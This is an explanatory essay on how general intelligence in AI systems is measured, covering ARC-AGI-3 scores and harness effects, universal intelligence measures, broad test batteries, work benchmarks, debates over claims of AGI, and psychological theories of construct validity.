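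At the launch in March, the best frontier model (one of the most capable models at the time) scored 0.51%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 that spring. The table shows how fast scores changed. Its last two columns are for different *harnesses*, the software around a model that controls what the model sees, remembers and can do during a test.

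| When reported (2026) | Model | Official harness, later "Standard" | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | not reported |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | not reported |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | not reported |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

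The December figures come from Faisal, except for Fable's 97.7%. ARC Prize lists that score without naming the harness, but it must be the Provider Adapter, since Fable got 81.2% on the only other harness. All these scores are for games that ARC Prize doesn't publish. Contest entries, which run on limited hardware, reached 72.56%, and nobody has yet won the $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3.

### What the harness does

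A language model has no memory of its own between requests. Before each action, the harness sends it the current grid, as text, along with whatever the harness has kept from earlier. Changing what the harness keeps can change the score as much as changing the model can.

OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had settled a longstanding open problem in mathematics, scored only 7.8% on simple games. Its engineers found two causes in the harness ARC Prize was using in July. After each action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only a record of moves with brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. Even a strong model could play badly if it had to choose each move without its earlier reasoning.

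OpenAI then ran the same model with the settings it uses in its own products, which retain the model's reasoning and summarise older material instead of deleting it. On the public games the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. So part of the model's failure in the official result came from restrictions that OpenAI's customers would not normally impose, not from a lack of ability.

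OpenAI acknowledges that ARC Prize chose a plain harness to make the models' shortcomings easier to see and comparisons between them fairer. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that official scores use a standardised approach without provider-specific settings. If each company could supply its own software, a score might reflect engineering for these games more than what the model can do.

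Zeng and colleagues show that this worry is justified. Their harness, Schema, makes a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything the model has seen, and use it to plan. With Schema, and no change to the models' weights, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, and a combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 scored 98.98%. These scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers reran games with scores below 80 using a stronger model or setting and kept the better result. But the rise from 13% to 95% is too large for reruns alone to explain. By Chollet's definition, much of the rise came from priors that people supplied, since the researchers told the model how to go about learning a game.

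OpenAI's two settings, by contrast, contain no advice about games. They let the model keep its own thoughts, which isn't considered help when people do it. By September, ARC Prize was publishing results for both kinds of harness. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the company's own record of the model's reasoning, which outsiders can't read, and condenses long histories.

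Astra's results suggest that the main thing the Standard harness lacked was memory. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored between 98.4% and 99.9% across four reasoning-length settings. With the Standard harness, its score rose from 38.6% at the medium setting to 62.7% at the maximum, so longer reasoning apparently made up for some of the missing memory. Longer reasoning also reduced the cost from $48,090 to $26,098, because the model finished the games in fewer actions.

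The Provider Adapter result is better evidence of whether a model can learn an unfamiliar game, because a model that fails after losing its earlier thoughts may still be able to learn. The Standard result is also useful, since writing good notes for someone who has forgotten everything is a skill. Fable 5.2 had more of that skill than GPT-6.2 Astra, or at least coped better without its memory. A reader comparing models needs both numbers. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave only the 99.9% and said that the model "saturates" the benchmark.

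### A new capacity or another trained skill?

The speed of the rise doesn't show whether models became better at learning or companies trained them for this kind of game, since either would be expected to raise scores quickly. In February 2026, before the launch, Chollet wrote that he expected models to master ARC-AGI-3 in about a year, and that scores would "go up fast" if the big laboratories targeted it as they had targeted ARC-AGI-2. A commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, quotes the post. In September, according to Hacker News' *GPT-6 Astra*, he wrote that progress had come about twice as fast as he had expected.

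The argument that these tests measure a trained skill starts with the static puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* argues that reasoning models' performance is still tied to what they already know, which it calls *knowledge-dependent overfitting*. Ordinary overfitting to a test means learning its particular questions. In this case, the model hasn't seen the hidden questions, but it knows the format and the usual kinds of rule so well that new puzzles of the same family are no longer very new to it. The researchers who retrained Olmo 3 on reworked puzzles found a similar effect on a small scale.

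ARC stores the colours in its grids as digits, and testers give models the grids in that form. ARC Prize reported in its analysis of the 2025 results that a model's reasoning referred to the correct colours for the digits, although the testers had not given it the colour code. The model had evidently seen a good deal of ARC material in training, so the format was probably familiar to it. This doesn't show that it had seen the answers, and knowing the colour code isn't enough to solve the tasks.

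If the static puzzles had measured a general ability to learn, good solvers should also have done fairly well at the games. In July, GPT-5.6 had 92.5% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 games. The harness explains some of that gap, but the model reached only 38.3% on the public games even with its memory restored. On ARC Prize's list, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small have similar ARC-AGI-2 scores, 83.9% and 81.7%, but Sonnet has 72.44% on ARC-AGI-3 and Inkling has 2.55%. The list doesn't include the harness each model used, so some of this difference may also come from the harness. Still, a high score on the puzzles did not guarantee a similar score on the games.

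The case for a real gain rests on how the newer models play. ARC Prize examined Astra's games and found that it built compact symbolic models of unfamiliar environments, writing a game's mechanics as logical rules and inventing a shorthand to keep track of the situation and plan. In the falling puzzle, that would be like writing "a square moves down while the space below is empty" and using this rule to work out the position ten moves ahead. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes similar behaviour in Claude Opus 5, which translated tasks into algebra and worked out equations for reflections without being prompted.

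These models can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game from very little experience of it. Memorised answers can't explain their results, because the games were not public and a player that didn't find out how each one worked would waste actions and lose marks. Testers can also check a model's written rules against the actual game, which makes them better evidence than correct answers alone.

That ability might come from training on similar games. A company could build thousands of small grid worlds and reward a model for finishing them quickly until it formed the habit of writing down rules and testing them. Schema gave older models much the same habit through instructions, and their scores on the public games rose sharply. So the older models may already have reasoned well enough and mainly lacked memory and a sound procedure. If so, part of the large gain between spring and autumn came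 from using existing abilities better.

Training of that kind can be legitimate. Schools also teach children to test their guesses and keep notes, and people still regard their later learning as real. But a habit that works only on coloured grids is another trained skill, while one that also helps a model learn accounting software or a new laboratory instrument would be much of what people mean by general intelligence.

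Some evidence comes from outside the benchmark. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a commercial card game released after the model's training data ended. This is a different sort of game with a lot of text, and the model could see and control it through an ordinary computer. According to Faisal, the ARC Prize team also pointed to AI's recent proofs in mathematics, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, as work that draws on the same combination of goal-setting, planning, memory and exploration. These successes make it unlikely that the models are good only at grids. They are weaker evidence that a single ability to learn explains them all, because companies also train their models heavily on mathematics and computer use.

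A more direct check would be to test what else a system can do with a rule it has just found. *PotARCin* (2026) uses the original ARC puzzles to test whether a system that produces the right grid has learned the rule as a skill it can reuse in closely related ways. For example, someone who understands the falling puzzle should be able to spot a wrong answer or make up another puzzle with the same rule. A system that can only complete the grid has learned something narrower than its score suggests.

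Neither kind of evidence shows how efficient these models are by Chollet's full definition. Within a game, Astra needs about as little experience as a person, or less. Before the game, it learned from more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes, and perhaps from a great many games. Joscha Bach's complaint that an intelligent system shouldn't have to read the whole internet therefore applies to Astra. One possible reply is that the human brain also took an enormous amount of experience to evolve, and people inherit the result. Chollet handled this by allowing the priors that humans are born with and counting everything beyond them, but nobody outside the companies has the information to do that for Astra.

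The money and computing power used to produce an answer are easier to record. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of results on the benchmarks, finds that systems with similar accuracy can differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots each score against its cost. This shows which systems reach a given score for less money, though a system that answers cheaply may have been very expensive to train.

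### The plan for ARC-AGI-4

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It describes its benchmarks as measuring the "residual gap" between current systems and that goal, and has never presented a high score on any one version as proof of general intelligence. Each version is a set of tasks that people find manageable and machines don't. When machines master one set, the organisers look for another. They announced this purpose in advance, so replacing ARC-AGI-3 doesn't change the standard for AGI.

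A test used this way is supposed to be most informative when machines fail it, so its most serious errors are failures that wrongly suggest a machine lacks the ability. In the spring of 2026, readers could reasonably have taken scores below 1% as a sign that language models were very bad at learning unfamiliar games. Schema's results in July, with models that included Opus 4.8, suggest that a better procedure and a working memory were enough to give models much of this ability.

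Faisal reports that the foundation hopes to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. It is meant to address an "invention gap" with tasks that require new ideas instead of applying known ones. This would be a bigger change than the move from puzzles to games. A machine's failure at the earlier tasks looked significant because untrained people can solve them. Most people rarely invent anything on demand, so a machine could fail the new tasks without lacking any ability that an ordinary person has.

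Marking will also be harder. A program can check a grid or count actions, but someone has to judge whether an idea is new and whether it is any good. The testers could keep marking simple by choosing inventions that they already know but that no system has been trained on. They would then have to be sure that the training data contained nothing similar, which is harder to control than it is for a game they designed themselves.

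## Do wide test batteries, degrees and jobs make better tests?

Engineers can train a machine to make coffee, resolve pronouns or solve puzzles on coloured grids. Training it separately for everything people do would take far more work, so one way to reduce false passes is to test many different abilities. The test's designers then have to choose the tasks and decide how much each one counts.

### The widest possible test

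Legg and Hutter took breadth to its limit in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and measure it with the formula

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, which is anything that chooses actions, and μ is an environment, which returns an observation and a reward after each action. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and wins the coins if it is right. With fair coins it should always guess one, but if the coins are heavily biased, a good agent will notice and change its guess. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which is at most 1. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate.

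K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so a 10-bit environment counts about a thousand times as much as a 20-bit one. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter favour the simple ones because they regard Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits, as part of intelligence. For example, people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same four numbers and then 58.

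An agent can't score well by mastering one task. Deep Blue would do superbly at chess, but chess has a tiny weight, and Deep Blue would score very little elsewhere. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation and usually repeats it, because that program can exploit simple patterns almost anywhere. Because much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, they wondered whether people would score much higher than some learning programs.

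Nobody can calculate Υ, because that would require knowing which program is the shortest. Every shorter program would have to be ruled out, and no general method can tell whether a program that is still running will ever produce the answer. Legg and Hutter accept this because they were offering a definition, not a practical test. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) estimates the score by running agents in a sample of environments.

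The weights are a deeper problem. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity below 100 bits, even though almost all environments are above that. A program's length also depends on the language it is written in, or more precisely on the "reference machine" that runs it. Changing the machine alters any program's length by at most a fixed amount.

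Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that an agent's score can depend almost entirely on the choice of machine. Suppose the machine has a very short code for an environment where pressing one button first brings full reward for ever and pressing the other brings none. If that short code gives the environment 99.9% of the weight, every agent that starts with the right button scores at least 0.999 and every other agent scores at most 0.001, whatever else they can do. With a suitable machine, an agent that does nothing can come arbitrarily close to the top score. AIXI, the theoretical agent that gets the highest score on one machine, can come close to the lowest on another.

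Leike and Hutter found no principled way to exclude such a contrived machine as unnatural, though defenders can object that nobody would choose it. Even if a machine must translate easily into a standard one, someone still has to choose the standard. Hutter helped to invent the measure, which makes their conclusion that it is "entirely subjective" more credible. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to relate intelligence to performance in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for these weights. Simplicity is an odd basis for a test of practical ability, since people care about complex environments such as hospitals and kitchens.

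### Ten domains of human ability

A practical battery also has weights, but readers can at least see them. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its categories come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from over a century of research into which mental test scores correlate in people. The theory divides general intelligence into broad abilities, and divides those into narrower ones. The battery has ten domains worth 10 points each, and a score of 100 means AGI.

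| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

OpenAI has since released much stronger models, so the pattern of scores is now more interesting than the totals. GPT-5 got nearly full marks in the three domains it could best learn from text, but no marks for storing new memories. The battery tests this with requests such as summarising the end of a draft novel that the user shared the day before.

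Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples, but they don't fix a set of questions. Anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. The lack of fixed questions makes the battery harder to train for, and they also advise graders to reword questions in case a model has seen them. They accept the disadvantage that two graders may reach different totals.

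Ready-made human tests would bring back the problem of contamination. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues note in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (2026) that such tests are usually small and that they, or similar tests, have probably appeared in models' training data. A model could then pass a test of understanding other people's beliefs by matching its questions to similar ones from training.

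### What an average hides

Adding up the points gives the same result as taking the arithmetic mean of the ten percentages. A geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root:

(x_1 × x_2 × … × x_10)^(1/10)

Three invented systems show the difference.

| System | Nine domains | Tenth domain | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% each | 90% | 90% | 90% |
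| B | 100% each | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| C | 100% each | 1% | 90.1% | 63% |

A and B have the same arithmetic mean, though B might be unable to remember anything overnight. Their geometric means differ because a zero in any domain makes the whole score zero. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts. The geometric mean fits that comparison better than their own total, in which strength in one domain makes up for the lack of another.

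But the geometric mean is too sensitive near zero. B and C are almost identical, yet one percentage point raises the result from 0% to 63%, so a generous grader could greatly raise a system's score. GPT-4 and GPT-5 would also both score zero, which would hide all the progress between them. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that a total of 90% could conceal a complete lack of long-term memory storage, and recommend publishing the whole profile. The profile is better than either average because people can decide which gaps matter for their purpose.

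### Tools and human-shaped categories

The score of zero for memory depends on what counts as part of the machine. A language model can work from a long record of a project included in its input, and it can search for facts that it doesn't reliably remember. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn against mistaking them for real breadth.

People use workarounds too. Someone with a poor memory might keep a diary, and their friends judge them by how well they manage with it. It is also hard to say where the machine's own abilities end. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering uses its skill with language to make up for weak logic, but GPT-5 took the test in a mode that allows this.

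The best reason to discount a workaround is that it stops working. Hendrycks and colleagues expect long records to require too much computation and become too confusing for work that depends on weeks of accumulated context. Testers could check this by giving a system a month-long project with its usual tools and asking it in the fourth week about a decision from the first. If it did as well as a human colleague, it would hardly matter how it stored the decision. They could also run the test without the tools and report both results, as ARC Prize does with its two harnesses.

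The choice of categories is harder to defend. The theory behind them describes differences between people, so it gives no separate category to an ability that all adults share equally, or to one that no human has. A deaf and blind graduate could lose 20 points for vision and hearing, and more for memory tests that use pictures or sounds, without being any less generally intelligent. A machine with an unfamiliar mix of abilities could be misjudged in the same way. Full marks are therefore more plausibly sufficient for general intelligence than necessary for it.

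### Separating depth from breadth

Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", a framework from 2023, classifies systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can do, without combining the two into one number. As Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) describe the levels in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, a "competent" general system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "expert" at the 90th and a "virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The language models of about 2024 were only "emerging" AGI, the level below competent. AlphaGo, which plays only the board game Go, was a virtuoso but narrow system. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) explains that the framework grades autonomy on a third scale, so a system need not act independently to rank highly on the other two.

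This prevents great skill at one task from counting as generality, but it still allows a gap like system B's, because a system can do well at "most" tasks and fail completely at the rest. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also criticise the framework for treating breadth as a choice between narrow and general. They propose five degrees of generality, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes as depending on the number and variety of tasks an agent has mastered.

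*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that the laboratory that wrote the framework still chooses the tasks. Google DeepMind's later proposal, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), acknowledges that existing efforts do not cover the full breadth of human cognition or compare machines with people robustly. It offers a new list of the human abilities that an AGI should match.

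### A university degree

In Goertzel's test, a robot has to earn a university degree. Lecturers set the work independently of the robot's makers, and much of it is new each year. A student also has to build on last term's material, so the test covers the long-term learning for which GPT-5 got no points.

Exam results alone would be much weaker evidence. Prunty and colleagues similarly argue that employers look for what distinguishes applicants because they can usually assume that every adult has the same basic ability to perceive, reason and communicate. A law degree shows an employer that someone knows contract law, and the employer takes for granted that the same person will remember a client's instructions the next morning. A machine could know more contract law than any graduate and still forget those instructions.

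Exams are also easy to prepare a machine for, because so many textbooks, lecture notes and past papers are online. Seminar discussions, group projects and a dissertation on an unanswered question are harder to rehearse. A test that kept only the exams, because they are the easiest part to run, would lose most of what makes it informative.

Even the full test gives little evidence of ability in subjects outside the degree. A mathematics student may never have to write a history essay. Employers can guess that a mathematics graduate could learn to write one, but they base that guess on experience with human graduates.

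### A job, or a long list of jobs

Nilsson's employment test is broader. He asked only that machines be able to automate jobs, partly because many of today's jobs will disappear, as buggy-whip making did. Muehlhauser, writing for MIRI, suggested a standard list of economically important jobs with an exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for an American commercial driver's licence.

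In the same piece, he showed what could go wrong by describing a "Kludge AI", a bundle of the best narrow programs of its day. It is superhuman at a few tasks, mediocre at some and terrible at most. Its scores on different tasks might even be correlated, as people's are, because extra computing power would improve many of its parts at once. But it might not be able to solve an unfamiliar problem or apply what it had learned in one field to another.

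If the list of jobs were published, a company could write a separate program for each one. The cost would grow only roughly in proportion to the length of the list. Forty jobs might take forty times as much engineering as one, which a rich company could afford. Block's table of conversations, by contrast, was impossible to build because every extra word multiplied the number of entries. To detect a bundle of separate programs, testers would have to include jobs that were not on the list and watch how the machine learned them.

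### Modern tests of work

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) built *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark, from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. It covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy, and 220 of its tasks are public. They found that the best models were approaching experts in the quality of the finished work, and that performance was rising roughly linearly over time. Models did better when they had more context, more time to reason and more supporting software.

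A model could complete every sample task from an occupation and still be unable to hold the job, because the tasks are well defined and come with the relevant files. An employee also has to find out what the client wants, notice that a file is missing and remember why the last version was rejected.

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in October 2025, tests work that is closer to whole jobs. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and game development. The best AI agent at its launch produced work that a client would accept on only 2.5% of them. The projects, file formats and marking all differ from GDPval's, so the gap between the results has no single explanation. Both results predate the models of 2026, so they don't show what machines can do now. They do show that conclusions about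 whether AI can do "work" can depend heavily on what testers include in a task.

Prunty and colleagues think a total score is the wrong thing to measure. Knowing that an athlete can clear two metres helps predict her next jump better than knowing that she cleared 85% of her attempts at unknown heights. They therefore rate each benchmark question from 0 to 5 on how much it requires each of 18 basic abilities, such as working memory, and estimate the level at which a system starts to fail. They also asked 410 employees in six fields how important each ability was in their work.

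The employees' answers converged on a shared core of abilities. If different jobs draw on the same core, twenty jobs are not twenty independent tests of a machine. But a machine that lacked part of the core would probably fail at many of the jobs, so a tester could discover that without trying every occupation.

### Do work benchmarks measure something else?

In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) tested whether benchmarks of paid work and multi-step tool use measure anything that other benchmarks don't. Zhu used data from Artificial Analysis's leaderboard as of 6 July 2026, covering twelve benchmarks and 421 model configurations (each a model at a particular effort setting). Four of the benchmarks were economic, including GDPval. The main results are based on only the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

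Zhu used two methods to test whether a single number could summarise the twelve benchmarks, and they gave opposite answers. The first looked for a factor that the four economic benchmarks shared with one another but not with the other eight. Zhu found none under a rule fixed before the analysis, and a single general factor was enough to describe all twelve. The second method hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A simple average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and a prediction from three factors explained 81%, so a single number did not capture all of the structure.

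The improvement is modest, and it reversed when Zhu used tree-based prediction methods, though these were less accurate overall. Using three factors also improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks. This suggests the whole set measures more than one thing, but it doesn't suggest that the extra thing is an ability to work. The other three economic benchmarks also helped predict the hidden one, and Zhu acknowledges that hiding all four at once would have been a stricter test.

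A company choosing between language models can apparently use a general index as a good first guide to their economic scores. The study compares benchmarks only with one another, so it can't show whether either kind of score reflects performance in an actual job.

### Can a list stand for everything?

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, object to the idea of a general benchmark. Their title alludes to a children's book in which Grover, from *Sesame Street*, visits a museum supposed to contain everything in the whole wide world. After several rooms of assorted objects, he opens a door marked "everything else" and finds himself outside.

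They argue that AI researchers make the museum's mistake by treating a few influential benchmarks as milestones on the way to flexible, general systems. Every benchmark is a finite collection that particular people put together for particular reasons, and what it leaves out is unlimited. A high score shows that a system does well on that collection. Calling the collection "general" doesn't make it represent everything else, and neither does adding more tests, because the collection is still finite.

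This is a good argument against defining general intelligence by a list, but a weaker one against using a list as evidence, since people often learn about a large population from a small sample. A pollster can question a thousand voters and draw conclusions about millions, and Shieber defended the Turing test with the same reasoning. But the pollster knows which population the voters came from and chooses them at random.

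Nobody has a list of all possible tasks. Legg and Hutter's set of environments is the nearest thing to one, but people can reasonably disagree about how to weight the environments. Official lists of work activities are much narrower and easier to sample. A test that drew tasks at random from such a list could support conclusions about the work on that list, provided nobody had trained the system for those particular tasks. Raji and colleagues' objection applies when someone extends those conclusions to everything a mind can do.

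### The argument from breadth

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue that current language models are generally intelligent because they succeed in so many fields. They reason that people judge one another's intelligence from behaviour alone, and that "No single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*).

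Johnson, who wrote about the comment for the University of California, describes three tiers of evidence. The lowest is ordinary literacy and conversation. The next is expert performance, such as gold medals at academic olympiads and doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary discovery, which very few people achieve. The four researchers said that the best models had reached the first two tiers, and that nobody demands the third of people. They also deny that general intelligence requires a human way of thinking. They say it doesn't require perfection or mastery of every task either, since people have false memories and nobody can do everything.

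Ten tests can be much stronger evidence than one, but only if the same shortcut doesn't pass them all. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of being general before testing, general systems always pass, and narrow systems pass each test half the time. One pass raises the probability that the system is general to about 18%. If a narrow system's chances on the ten tests are independent, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten, so ten passes raise the probability to about 99%. But if narrow systems pass by a shortcut that works on all ten tests, the other nine passes add no evidence, and the probability stays at about 18%.

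In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in effect that the tests do share shortcuts. Companies increasingly train models on the benchmarks or on artificial data that closely resemble them, so a model that does well on many benchmarks may still fail at something new. The paper compares the models with pigeons that learned to pick out photographs containing people. The pigeons succeeded even with photographs they had never seen, but this didn't show that they could reason flexibly about anything else.

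Their comparison of how people and models judge news sources is better evidence. The two often reached the same verdict, but people became less confident when the evidence was thin or conflicting, while models tended to answer confidently even when told in the question that the evidence was uncertain. This is a real difference in judgement, and a test that marked only the verdicts would miss it. However, confident people who overlook uncertainty are still generally intelligent.

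Quattrociocchi and colleagues also argue that AI solved some open problems in mathematics by rapidly recombining known techniques, and that some of those problems had stayed open because they were obscure. But obscurity explains only some of the solutions, and human mathematicians recombine known techniques too.

Some of their other evidence is out of date. They cite studies from 2023 to show that AI could reliably do only a small part of most jobs. They also describe current systems as brittle when faced with novelty. GPT-6 Astra's success at learning games it had never seen counts against that description, though games present only a small part of the novelty a system could face.

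In the comments on Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin raised a more basic objection. He argued that it isn't biased to ask for more evidence from a machine than from a person, because we already know that people have human brains and that engineers built the machine to produce humanlike answers. He compared this to a shopper who can tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but would need more evidence after learning that a nearby factory was making convincing imitation fruit.

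Maudlin is right that the same performance can be weaker evidence about a machine than about a person, because the prior probability of general intelligence and the chance of passing without it are different. He also holds that no output alone could be enough, because a large enough lookup table could produce it. Moor's and Shieber's replies to Block also apply to this argument. Each success in a field for which a model had no special training makes it less likely that the model is relying on a shortcut.

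Another commenter, Daniel Story, noticed that Chen and colleagues shift their definition of general intelligence. They first describe it as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They later dismiss the requirement for a body as a bias towards humans, although controlling a body is arguably one of those tasks. *Turing cycles* (2026), a philosopher's blog post, answers the question in their title with yes in one sense and no in another, because human-level intelligence is a "grab bag of abilities".

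Success across many fields is good evidence that current models are broadly capable, and it is much harder to explain away than success at chess or at working out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. It is weaker evidence about abilities that most of those tests don't measure because people normally have them, such as remembering last month's work or recognising when there isn't enough information to decide. More exams would strengthen that evidence only if some of them tested those abilities directly.

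## How can anyone check what a test measures?

A shopkeeper can check a scale with a one-kilogram weight. No such standard exists for general intelligence, so researchers need indirect evidence to tell whether a test measures it. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about what that evidence should be.

### A network of predictions

In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl proposed checking a test against a theory of the trait it is meant to measure. The theory predicts how the trait relates to behaviour and to other traits, and scores on a good test should follow those predictions. They called this set of relations a *nomological network*, or network of laws, though the laws may be only statistical tendencies.

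In one of their invented examples, students with high scores on test X sweat more from the palms when told they have failed a psychology exam, with a correlation of 0.50. X might measure proneness to anxiety, but ambitious students also dislike failing, so it might measure academic ambition instead. If X measures anxiety, it should also correlate with how tense a student seems to friends and how badly electric shocks disrupt the student's thinking. If it measures ambition, it should correlate with career aims. In the example, X has correlations of 0.45 with tension and 0.55 with disrupted thinking, but doesn't correlate with career aims.

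A network for general intelligence in machines might predict that high scorers learn an unfamiliar job faster than low scorers, and that they still score higher when testers reword the questions. It might also predict that scores depend little on how many similar questions a system has practised.

When a prediction fails, either the test or the theory may be wrong. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a researcher who finds that scores for vocabulary, arithmetic and general information rise and fall together, and concludes that intelligence is skill with words. Then a block puzzle that the tester explains entirely in mime also correlates strongly with the rest. The tests were fine, but the researcher's idea of intelligence was too narrow.

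A test can become more trustworthy than the judgements that first supported it. People trusted early thermometers because the readings roughly matched what felt hot. Thermometers then proved more consistent than people's sense of heat, and physicists eventually explained why heat makes mercury expand, so nobody now checks a thermometer by touch. Researchers might likewise trust a test of machine intelligence at first because its results match experts' judgements, and later use it to correct those judgements, but only if the test revealed regularities that the experts had missed.

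Cronbach and Meehl wanted researchers to estimate how valid a test is rather than declare it valid. Suppose someone defines creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with knowledge of arithmetic. Then at least 0.40² = 16% of the variation in its scores is unrelated to creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with success at a laboratory problem that requires invention, roughly 36% or more of the variation is relevant. The relevant share probably lies between 36% and 84%, and further studies could narrow the range.

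Few psychologists have done this work. As a result, Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, the validity of many popular measures is unknown. AI researchers who borrow a well-known human test can't assume that anyone has validated it even for humans.

### From scores to decisions

Samuel Messick of the Educational Testing Service moved attention from the test to what people do with the scores. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, he argued that validity covers both the meaning of a score and the social values involved in using it. On this view, a test is valid only for a particular interpretation. For example, a vocabulary score may be a good basis for choosing a child's next book but a bad one for hiring an engineer.

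Michael Kane turned this view into a procedure in which testers write out each step from the performance to the decision and find evidence for every one. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to his framework, lists four steps. For a driving test, they would be:

- Scoring: the examiner's marks correctly record how the learner drove.
- Generalisation: the learner would get similar marks from another examiner on another route.
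- Extrapolation: the marks reflect how the learner will drive alone, at night and in heavy traffic.
- Implications: a pass is a good enough reason to issue a licence.

Excellent evidence for one step doesn't make up for missing evidence at another. For example, two driving examiners may agree perfectly about how well a learner drove in the test, even if the learner will speed when no examiner is in the car.

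### A cause behind the score

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, thought both approaches had made validity too complicated. They said a test is valid for measuring a trait if the trait exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A mercury thermometer meets both conditions, because temperature is real and a higher temperature makes the mercury expand.

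Their conditions rule out tests that predict well for the wrong reason. Children's shoe size predicts their vocabulary, but measuring feet isn't a vocabulary test, because learning words doesn't make feet grow.

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares the three theories as guides to testing language models and prefers Cronbach and Meehl's. He thinks Borsboom and colleagues demand too much, because it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to have a capacity for reasoning beyond behaving in ways that resemble human reasoning. Researchers who look inside models have mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as particular places or addition. He thinks Messick and Kane explain how to justify a conclusion about reasoning but offer little help in working out what reasoning is. Cronbach and Meehl's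 network defines reasoning by how it relates to memory, knowledge and particular tasks.

Freiesleben therefore proposes that researchers draw up the network before they write any questions. They would then build a benchmark for each narrow task, such as continuing a series, combine the results into scores for broader abilities, and check whether the scores correlate as the network predicts. This check is easier with machines in one respect, because psychologists struggle to get the same people to sit dozens of tests.

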